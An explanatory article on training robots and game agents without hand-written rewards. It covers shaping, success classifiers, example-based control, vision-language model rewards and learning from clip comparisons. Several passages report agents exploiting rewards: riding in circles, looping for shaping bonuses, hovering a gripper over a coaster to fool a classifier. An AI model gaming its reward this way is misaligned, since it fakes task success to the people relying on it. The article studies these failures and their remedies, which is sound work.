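# Training robots and game-playing agents from short instructions and small sets of examples

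## Reward functions and the work of writing one by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games and controllers that make robots walk. In a board game, the reward can be based on who wins under the rules. Clearing a table has no such rule, so somebody must write a reward function, a program that takes in what the robot did and returns a number. Writing and tuning this function by hand, and setting up any sensors or simulator variables it needs, is usually called reward engineering.

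Researchers have tried to get the same result as a hand-written reward function from much shorter input, such as a typed sentence, some photographs of the finished task, choices between pairs of video clips, or a few demonstrations (recordings of a person or a robot doing the task correctly). To judge these methods, readers need to know something about what a reward function does in training and why writing one is hard.

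### What training maximises

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that turns the observation into the action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to reset. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines an observation as a partial description of the world and a state as a complete one. The difference matters for robots because a simulator can report its whole state, with exact positions, speeds and contacts, while a real robot has only its sensors.

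The reward function gives a number $r_t$ at step $t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of those numbers:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $T$ is the number of steps in it. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, since both the policy and the world can involve chance. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) omits the discount from the sum, which works when episodes have a fixed end.

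Only $r_t$ in the formula refers to the task. If the designer wanted the mug upright but left that out of the reward function, training does not favor keeping it upright.

### Sparse and dense reward

A sparse reward is given only on success. In the standard form, which Müller and Kudenko (2025) give in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step. Such a reward is easy to state but hard to learn from, because an untrained agent moves more or less at random. Until some random movement finishes the task, every episode scores zero, however close it came. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a simulator's own success test as the reward for teaching a simulated arm to open a cabinet door. Training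 failed completely in all but one of the runs.

A dense reward also scores intermediate steps. This speeds up learning, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward without the designer noticing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

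Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the mistake in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 in total, and a move back loses 1. An agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip, and if it continues indefinitely, its total eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

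The cure is to charge for lost ground at the same rate. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When an action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, add to the task's reward the shaping term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each place nearer the goal and there is no discount, a forward move earns a reward of 2 and a backward move earns −4. The round trip now totals −2, the same as two moves without a bonus.

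The general argument takes one line. Summed over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This amount depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total equally and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other change apart from rescaling the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

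Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition on endings also covers episodes cut off by a time limit, a common way for a robot's attempt to end. The guarantee holds even when the potential is badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a model's fallible judgement of images, and cites an earlier proof that the potential may even change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is more cautious. He writes that the guarantee holds only under certain conditions once a learner reuses stored experience or rescales its rewards, and that nobody has settled how fast the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

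The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko tested agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which is the best choice in theory. Agents that initially estimated every action's value at 1, or at −1, had not converged after 100,000 training steps, while an agent with initial estimates of zero converged quickly.

### A mug and a coaster

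One of the tasks that Singh and colleagues used makes a good worked example. A robot arm must push a mug onto a coaster. In the simulated version the gripper moves in a flat plane, the mug starts anywhere in an area of 20 by 15 centimetres, and success means a final position within 3 centimetres of the goal. Write $m_t$ for the position of the mug at step $t$ and $c$ for that of the coaster, in metres. A yes/no reward is then

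$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert m_t-c\rVert\le 0.03\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a distance reward is

$$r_t=-\lVert m_t-c\rVert$$

The yes/no reward only requires knowing whether the mug is close enough to the coaster. On a real table, a switch under the coaster or a person watching could detect this. The distance reward requires the mug's position at every step, even when the arm blocks the camera's view of it.

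It also has a gap. The mug does not move until the arm touches it, so the reward stays flat during the whole approach and gives no guidance there. The obvious repair is a term for the distance from the gripper, at $h_t$, to the mug:

$$r_t=-\lVert m_t-c\rVert-w\,\lVert h_t-m_t\rVert$$

The gripper's position can be calculated from the joint angles, but the weight $w$ has to be chosen. If $w$ is very small, the approach adds almost nothing to the reward. If it is large, the gripper loses reward whenever it backs off, which it may have to do, because an arm that starts between the mug and the coaster must go around the mug before it can push it the right way. Every step now also has a negative reward, so ending the episode early limits the loss. If the episode stops when the mug falls off the table, knocking it off can earn a higher total reward than succeeding slowly. The designer then adds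 a penalty for knocking the mug off, and that penalty needs its own weight.

Potential-based shaping avoids the changed incentives. The designer can keep the yes/no reward and add shaping with the potential $\Phi=-\lVert m-c\rVert$ before the end of the episode and $\Phi=0$ at the end. With $\gamma=0.99$, a push that brings the mug from 20 centimetres to 19 earns $0.20-0.99\times0.19\approx0.012$, and a push out to 21 centimetres loses about 0.008. But a slip of one millimetre away from the coaster earns about 0.001, when it should be penalized. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives the wrong reward for some small moves in this way. The error doesn't change which policy is best, though it may affect early learning. The shaped reward also needs the same tracking of the mug as the plain distance reward.

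### The bill on a real robot

Much of the effort goes into that tracking. Singh and colleagues list what earlier projects installed to compute a reward: thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture or a computer-vision system to follow objects, and accelerometers to measure how far a door had opened. Each new task needs its own setup, and a robot that depends on one cannot keep learning in a room without it. Their own policy worked from an 84-by-84-pixel camera image so that nobody had to program an object detector, but a distance reward for the mug would have required one anyway.

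A designer can save work by rewarding only what the robot already measures. Singh and colleagues tried this with a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. They based the reward on the gripper's distance from a target position. The gripper reached the target, but the cloth was not on the box.

Once the terms of a reward are written, people have to tune their weights. *OIL* (2026), a recent controller for humanoid robots that handle objects, has a reward with eight weighted terms. Closeness of the hand to its target has weight 1.0, unwanted collisions 0.5, tracking the object's position 0.2 and smoothness of movement 0.1. No theory supplies such numbers, so people find them by training a policy, watching what it does, changing a weight and training again. *OmniRetarget* (2025), another humanoid project, describes the tuning of such terms in earlier work as "tedious and fragile". On hardware,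 every round also takes robot time. The mug task took Singh and colleagues about 90 minutes of real-world practice, so twenty versions of a reward at that rate would take 30 hours, not counting the work of putting the mug back.

The problem has persisted through several generations of learning algorithms. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots still typically relies either on people labeling episodes by hand or on complex, brittle reward functions tuned by trial and error.

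### Why simulated walking is different

A policy needs its reward function only during training. The finished policy runs on observations alone, so the reward can use measurements that the robot will never have, provided that training takes place where they exist, such as in a simulator, where all of them are freely available.

Walking is well suited to a hand-written reward. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk with a reward of fewer than ten terms. The two main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The others concern the height of the swinging foot, the angle and crossing of the feet, the posture of the joints, the tilt of the torso and the smoothness of the motor commands, with a small bonus for each time step on which the robot has not fallen. The simulator can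 compute all of these exactly. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, so a designer could try twenty versions of the reward in five hours without a physical robot. The method produced controllers for two real robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

Companies also design rewards this way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller trained entirely in simulation, with rewards for imitating recorded human walking, matching a commanded speed, saving power and withstanding pushes. Figure published this account itself and gave no failure rates.

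Even here, people still have to do some of the work by hand. Seo and colleagues note that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, and they present their short list as a response to the difficulty of tuning so many. *OmniRetarget* needs only five terms, with weights taken unchanged from earlier work, because it gives the robot clean reference motions to imitate. This seems to move the work rather than reduce it, since someone must now produce the motions. Hand-written rewards work well for walking in good part because the goal, a commanded speed, is already a number. If the goal is a tidy shelf, someone must still define "tidy", even when the simulator reports the position of every book.

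### Four questions for any substitute

Reports of a robot that learned from "one sentence" or "a few pictures" count only the task data, which is what the user provided for the new task. A method may also reuse a model that other people trained earlier on a large amount of pretraining data. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that supplies the reward in place of a hand-written rule, on about 45,000 robot episodes with progress scores. For a new task, the user gives it a sentence describing the task. For the mug task, Singh and colleagues supplied 80 photographs of successful outcomes and 25 yes/no answers during training, and their reward network learned each task separately, without reusing anything from other tasks. Lee and colleagues' method therefore uses far less task data than Singh and colleagues', but far more data in total. From here on, "small" refers to task data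 only.

Relying on pretraining is fair because one pretrained model can serve many tasks, while 80 photographs of mugs don't help a robot learn to shelve books. The work of pretraining is therefore shared across tasks. But a buyer whose robot or objects look nothing like those in the pretraining recordings has less reason to trust the result, so buyers need to know what the recordings contain.

Four questions bring most of this out:

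1. What does the person supply?
2. How much of it?
3. What other data or access does the method use?
4. Which engineered reward did the researchers compare it with?

"Access" in the third question includes simulator state, hours of robot practice and people to reset the scene, as well as pretrained models. Readers most often skip the fourth question. In the simulated tests of Singh and colleagues, a robot that learned from photographs and yes/no answers opened the cabinet door in nearly every attempt. The only hand-written reward in the comparison was the sparse one, which almost always failed. That is good evidence against a sparse reward, but they did not test their method against a dense reward based on the door's angle at every step.

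## Showing pictures of the finished task

The mug experiment used the photographs to train a success classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a camera image shows the completed task. That estimate replaces the hand-written reward. The user has to know what the finished task looks like, but not how to do it with a robot arm or how to measure success. To make the examples, they can put a mug on a coaster by hand, photograph it, shift it a little and photograph it again.

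### From photographs to a reward

Singh and colleagues worked in this order:

1. The user arranges the finished scene in various ways and photographs each one.
2. A program trains the classifier, with the photographs as successes and other images as failures.
3. The robot practises, and each camera image earns a reward equal to the logarithm of its estimated success probability.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy from these rewards.
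5. At fixed intervals the program picks one image from recent practice and asks the user whether it shows a success.
6. The program retrains the classifier with the answer, and practice continues under the corrected reward.

In symbols, if $s$ is the image, $y=1$ means success and $g$ is the classifier, the reward is

$$r(s)=\log p_g(y=1\mid s)$$

The logarithm matters most at the start of training. Suppose the classifier rates a poor early image at 0.001 and a slightly better one at 0.01. These probabilities differ by only 0.009, which gives the robot little guidance. Their natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, a difference of 2.3, and each further tenfold rise in the rating adds another 2.3. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the arm nears the goal. When they do, a set of photographs provides something close to a dense reward without anyone having to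 track the mug.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

The classifier needs pictures of failure as well as success, and failures are harder to collect because nobody can photograph every way of failing. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested a simple approach in which the failure images come from an agent that moves at random and the classifier never changes afterwards. In the mug task, such images would mostly show the mug near its starting place with the gripper somewhere else. The classifier can separate them from the success photographs by any feature that happens to differ, such as whether something covers the coaster.

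Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the classifier rates highly. Eventually the arm reaches scenes that resemble neither set of training images, where the ratings are more or less arbitrary. If holding the gripper over the coaster earns a rating of 0.95, the policy may settle there without moving the mug. Earning high reward without doing the intended task is called reward exploitation. The classifier can score well on held-out photographs and still be exploited in this way, because those photographs come from the same two sources as the training images.

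Fu and colleagues counter this with VICE, a method named after their paper's title. In every round of training, VICE adds the states the policy has just visited to the classifier's data as failures. Once the gripper has hovered over the coaster, the failures include images of hovering, so the classifier rates such images lower and the policy has to find something else.

But a policy that starts to succeed will also fill the failure set with real successes. To see why this does not ruin the reward, take equal numbers of images from both sets. The best possible classifier then gives an image $s$ the rating

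$$D(s)=\frac{p_{+}(s)}{p_{+}(s)+p_{\pi}(s)}$$

where $p_{+}(s)$ is how common $s$ is among the user's examples and $p_{\pi}(s)$ how common it is among the policy's states. Hovering never occurs in the examples, so its rating falls to zero. A real success that is equally common in both sets gets one half, which is still far better than zero. VICE uses a refined form of this classifier,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

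in which $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's own probability of taking action $a$. Because the formula already accounts for what the policy tends to do, the learned part $f$ can approach the log-probability of success even after the two sets have become alike, and $f$ supplies the reward. None of this helps when the camera cannot tell a failure from a success. If a mug held just above the coaster looks the same from overhead as a mug standing on it, both match the user's photographs.

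Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged robot to a spot 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The maze and pushing agents worked from images. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better. The last column gives the result for an agent that received the true yes/no reward.

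| Task | Success examples | Plain classifier | VICE | True yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the plain classifier, the four-legged robot ended about as far from the goal as it began. VICE did better than the true reward on the two harder tasks, although the walking results varied a lot between runs. VICE can do better because the true reward is sparse, while the learned one rises on the way to the goal.

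For pushing, they also compared VICE with a more demanding baseline, a hand-written dense reward of the same form as the two-term mug reward in the previous section, with $w=0.2$. VICE performed about as well as this reward, which needed the cylinder's exact position from the simulator. However, VICE needed 10,000 success examples, far more than a few photographs.

They also looked at a side effect of adding up log-probabilities. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total over an episode measures the chance of success at every single step. That suits balancing on a unicycle, whereas a mug only has to reach the coaster once. For such tasks Fu and colleagues derived a rule for success at least once. With $p_t$ for the chance of success at step $t$, and in a world without randomness, the value of an action is

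$$Q_t=\log\left(p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{V_{t+1}}\right)$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is the log-probability of succeeding later. Either this step succeeds, or it fails and a later one succeeds. With success probabilities set by hand, this rule brought a simulated running robot to within 0.97 of its target at the closest point, against 2.01 for the every-step rule, while the average distance was about the same. With learned classifiers, the two rules ended up about equally close to the goal.

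### Asking about the likeliest successes

The original VICE was too slow for a real arm. It learned only from fresh practice, so it needed millions of steps. It also required an action with every success example, which a photograph doesn't provide. Singh and colleagues switched to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. They drew the failures from the same store and sampled the missing actions from the current policy. To reduce the number of photographs needed, they added the questions to the user. They call the full method VICE-RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries.

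VICE-RAQ requests a label for the image with the highest success rating since the last request. A common rule in machine learning is to choose the examples on which the classifier is least certain, those rated near 0.5, but this worked poorly here. Labeling the top-rated image helps correct errors that the policy would otherwise exploit, since training steers the policy toward a failure rated at 0.99 and away from harmless, low-rated ones. Most practice images are also plain failures, so the top-rated one is more likely to provide a new example of success.

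In VICE-RAQ, a "yes" from the user adds the image to the success examples. A "no" changes nothing, because the image is already in the pool of failures. The answers therefore mainly provide extra success images from situations the user did not think to arrange. When Singh and colleagues asked the questions without VICE, the classifier learned from both answers, because it had no other source of new failures.

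A further problem is that neural networks tend to switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", and an abrupt reward is nearly as hard to learn from as a sparse one. The remedy is mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images $s_i$ and $s_j$ with equally blended labels:

$$\tilde{s}=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. A blend of 30% success photograph and 70% failure photograph gets the label 0.3. After training on enough of these blends, the rating tends to rise gradually from failure images to success images. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a cabinet door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt the mug task.

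### Results on a real arm

Singh and colleagues ran VICE-RAQ on a seven-joint Sawyer robot arm and tested each trained policy in 10 trials. In the book task, the arm had to put a book into any free slot on a shelf.

| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book into shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success photographs | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Practice steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
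| Practice time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the mug, the program showed the user an image to label every 250 steps, or roughly every three and a half minutes. The user labelled 25 of about 6,200 images, or 0.4%. Including the 80 photographs, the user made 105 judgements in total. Labelling every image would have taken about sixty times as many.

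The plain classifier's zeros are strong evidence that a few dozen photographs are not enough by themselves. The mug and book results also show that each addition contributes something the other doesn't, since neither reached 100% alone. Either addition was enough for draping, so that task doesn't distinguish them. Ten successes in ten trials is weak evidence of a 100% success rate, though, because a policy that succeeds three times in four would pass all ten about one time in eighteen.

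The gripper-distance reward that failed at draping was the only hand-written reward tested on the real arm. The agent trained on it received only the gripper's position, while VICE-RAQ received camera images, so the two differed in their inputs as well as their rewards. A designer who knew that moving straight to the target doesn't work would also have written a better reward, for example one that rewards the gripper for passing over the box first. The result shows that one crude reward fails on cloth, but not how a careful one would do.

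The simulated tests compared VICE-RAQ with training on the true sparse reward, using only 10 photographs per task and five runs of each method. VICE-RAQ solved the mug task in every run, while training with the sparse reward solved it in some. In the third task, lifting a tennis ball to a point 20 centimetres above the table, VICE-RAQ did far better than training with the sparse reward, which failed in most runs. Like the cabinet door test, these tests did not include a dense hand-written reward, so the pushing result of Fu and colleagues is still the better guide to how a learned reward compares with a good engineered one.

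### One photograph or many

A user could also supply a single photograph and reward the robot for matching it. That is enough when only one arrangement counts as finished. On the bookshelf, more than one free slot is acceptable, but any single photograph shows the book in only one. Singh and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a robot trained to match the picture would go to that slot even when it starts beside another. They gave the classifier photographs of the book in different slots, and the trained arm usually chose the nearest slot because getting there sooner earned more reward.

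More photographs bring a difficulty of their own, which Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, set out with Bayes' rule. The chance that a state $s$ counts as success is

$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})\;p(\text{success})}{p(s)}$$

The user's examples reveal only $p(s\mid\text{success})$, how often each state appears among the successes. The formula also requires $p(s)$, how often the user visits that state overall. Most methods implicitly assume that the user visits states as often as the robot does. For example, a person tidying a room mostly uses shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Under the usual assumption, the robot would prefer the eye-level shelves, though they are harder for it to reach. Photographing the outcomes in proportions that suit the robot would help avoid this error.

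### Leaving out the separate reward

The methods so far train two things, a classifier that supplies the reward and a policy that maximises it. Eysenbach and colleagues merge the reward into the learning algorithm and call the problem example-based control. Their classifier $C(s,a)$ estimates whether the task will be solved at some later time if the agent takes action $a$ now, with later successes counting for less. They set it up so that the ratio $C/(1-C)$ equals this discounted probability of future success. A perfect classifier then satisfies

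$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an equation of the same shape, with a reward where this one has the chance that $s$ itself is a success.

In training, the user's examples get the label 1. Every other state gets a label calculated from the classifier's rating of the next step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a next step rated at 0.2, the ratio for that step is $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and the current state's label is $0.2475/1.2475\approx0.198$. High ratings spread backwards from the examples, one step at a time, to the states that lead to them. The policy picks actions with high ratings.

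Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. Their method beat every other method, including VICE, on all seven tasks, and it made progress on hammering a nail and picking an object from a bin, which no other method did. In these tests, all the agents received exact positions as input. When given camera images instead, Eysenbach's method learned two reaching tasks and made progress on clearing an object from a table. One of the reaching tasks changed the object's size in every episode, so the agent could never reproduce its examples exactly and had to generalize.

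All the methods performed poorly on image versions of harder tasks. The classifier's outputs are also poorly calibrated, so a user cannot treat them as probabilities of success. No agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards, which were used only for scoring, so the comparison with reward engineering remains open.

### Success classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Several recent robot systems have gone back to a classifier that stays fixed during training, with the effort going into choosing its failure examples. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) typically uses 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, which take an operator about five minutes to collect, and reports over 95% accuracy for the classifier. Its system, HIL-SERL, also uses demonstrations and live corrections.

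That figure is less impressive than it sounds because each episode contains many images. At ten images a second, an episode of 150 steps lasts 15 seconds. If one failure image in twenty passed as a success, an episode in which the task was never completed would still contain about seven false rewards. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes a more careful version for four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module. The operator steers the arm and holds down a button while the part is correctly in place, which yields about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failures per task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as half-inserted parts, crooked parts, and a module touching the wrong slot. During training, the reward is 1 when the classifier's rating exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

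Their policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 test runs on each task. A fixed classifier with a yes/no reward resembles the method that scored zero on the Sawyer, so something else must explain the difference. The near misses may be one reason. The policy also started from 20 demonstrations, and an operator corrected it during training, which probably kept the arm away from the strange scenes where a fixed classifier goes wrong. Johannsmeier and Narang varied the controller and the teaching method but not the classifier, so their results don't show how much each part contributed.

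*WoVR+* (2026) trains its success classifier on near misses without staging them. An annotator marks the moment of first success in each successful recording. Every frame from then on is labelled a success, and all earlier frames and all frames of failed attempts are labelled failures. The last frames before success therefore serve as near misses. The policy practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show next. Once the classifier reports success, the reward stays on, so a single frame wrongly classified as a success can make the reward wrong for the rest of the episode.

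Predicted video introduces a new kind of mistake, because it can show an object passing through the gripper and still landing in the right place. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a surgical robotics project, trains its classifier on 2,310 hand-labelled clips, with a separate label for physically impossible events. The project counts an attempt as a failure if such an event comes before the success. It uses the classifier to score finished policies, not to train them, but the same check would make sense for a reward.

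Failures from real robots may become easier to obtain. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) offers 3,718 episodes left over from an evaluation of seven policies on 12 tasks. An operator labelled each episode a success, a failure or a success with a poor finish. The failures come from trained policies, so they should resemble the errors of a policy in training more closely than random movement does.

Another option is to ask a vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained model that takes images or video together with text, whether an attempt succeeded, instead of training a classifier. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) does this for real-robot tasks because labelled failures are expensive. The VLM judges 20 frames from each attempt five times, and the majority verdict becomes the reward. In *TOPReward* (2026), a VLM with no extra training scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly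 chosen failure 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the model's size. The trained success detector of Robometer, a specialised reward model, did so 93% of the time. The test used 279 recorded attempts, though, so it did not measure whether a policy trained on the VLM's scores would learn to exploit its mistakes.

Results are less encouraging when the reward is used to train a policy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. An unadapted VLM often produced false successes, marking the task as done when it was not, and the resulting policy was much weaker. When demonstrations were used to guide the wording of the VLM's prompt, the policy matched one trained on a hand-written success test, on average over three runs. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) trained a robot arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. Three videos of successful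 attempts per task replaced the person who pressed a key at each success. People still stepped in to guide the arm, but less often as it improved. The arm did not improve reliably with Lee and colleagues' general reward model, which did not distinguish well between near successes and real ones.

Some tasks need neither photographs nor a VLM. For passing an object, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) counts a grasp as successful when the gripper is closed and the wrist camera detects the object five times in a row. This rule uses only the robot's existing sensors. When such a short rule can define success, writing it is less work than collecting 80 photographs.

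## Comparing pairs of short clips

Photographs of a finished task only help if the task has a recognizable finished state. A backflip ends with the robot standing as it did before, and running at a steady speed has no end. People may not be able to control a robot's joints to make these movements, or write a formula for them, but they can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a training method on these choices in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The agent never receives the benchmark's own reward (the ground-truth reward), which the researchers kept for scoring.

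They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In an older approach, a trainer watches the agent and marks its actions as good or bad as they happen. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), points out that this is hard when the robot's body is unlike a human one, because the trainer can't easily tell whether a single movement was right.

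### The training loop

1. The policy practises, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves it with rewards from the current reward model.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from recent practice.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
4. The program retrains the reward model on the answers collected so far.
5. Practice continues under the revised reward, and new pairs go to the person.

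Practice, labelling and retraining run at the same time. The person judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step, so the method has to turn judgments of clips into rewards for individual steps.

### From choices to a reward

Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, and $\hat r(o,a)$ for the reward model's output when the agent takes action $a$ after observation $o$. Christiano and colleagues add up $\hat r$ over each clip and turn the two totals into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

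$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The sign $\succ$ means the person prefers the clip on the left. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the rewards in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second to 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the totals.

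Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $p$ for the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\bigl[\mu\log p+(1-\mu)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and one half if they called a tie. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, choosing the first clip adds $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$ to the loss. Choosing the second adds 1.31, and training then raises the second clip's total and lowers the first's.

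A single comparison doesn't show which moment made the chosen clip better, but the network can learn this from many comparisons because similar moments appear in many clips. For example, if clips with an upright landing are repeatedly chosen over a wide variety of others, the landing is what the chosen clips have in common.

People also press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a clip whose total is 10 higher should lose only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one slip would add 10 to the loss and pull the reward model hard in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers fall on each clip, which gives

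$$\hat P_e=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

The probability in the example drops from 0.73 to 0.71, and the slip now costs about 3 instead of 10.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they can't determine where zero lies. A reward model that gave every step 5 more points would predict the same choices. This offset can matter a lot when an episode can end early, as in the mug task. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from the robot tasks, but for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, even if nobody has said so.

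### What the raters read

Most of the people who compared the clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For each task they received a description of one or two sentences and a general rule to select the clip "in which better things happen". According to the description for Hopper, a one-legged robot, movement to the right mattered most, followed by the height of the body. Before comparing clips from an Atari game, the contractors had to play it for five minutes.

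The goal therefore starts as a written instruction, and the comparisons turn it into a numerical reward. Some instructions include guidance that a reward designer would normally build into the reward. The instruction for Ant, a four-legged robot, put standing upright before speed. An agent trained on the contractors' answers did much better on this task than one trained on scripted labels, in which a program picks the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. The ground-truth reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the contractors' preference.

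An agent learns different behaviour when the instruction changes. In the racing game Enduro, the usual instruction is to pass as many cars as possible. When the instruction was to stay level with the other cars, an agent trained on about 1,300 comparisons drove alongside them for much of the episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

Raters can only judge what they see. The benchmark's rewards penalise large motor forces, which aren't visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues dropped those penalties from the tasks. A designer who cares about energy use or motor wear would have to add such a penalty back by hand.

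### Results on robots and Atari games

The eight simulated robot tasks come with dense hand-written rewards based on distances, positions and speeds. These rewards are a more demanding baseline than the sparse rewards in most of the photograph experiments. Agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the hand-written rewards. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, the labelling takes 35 to 60 minutes.

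With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than with the ground-truth reward, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. On every task except Ant, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient. But each human result is a single run, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight tasks.

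The method worked less well on the seven Atari games. The agents learned from screen images, with the score blacked out so that the reward model couldn't use it. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, which covered about half a percent of the agent's practice. Agents trained on these human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse, and often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's score, but on Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on scripted labels never caught up.

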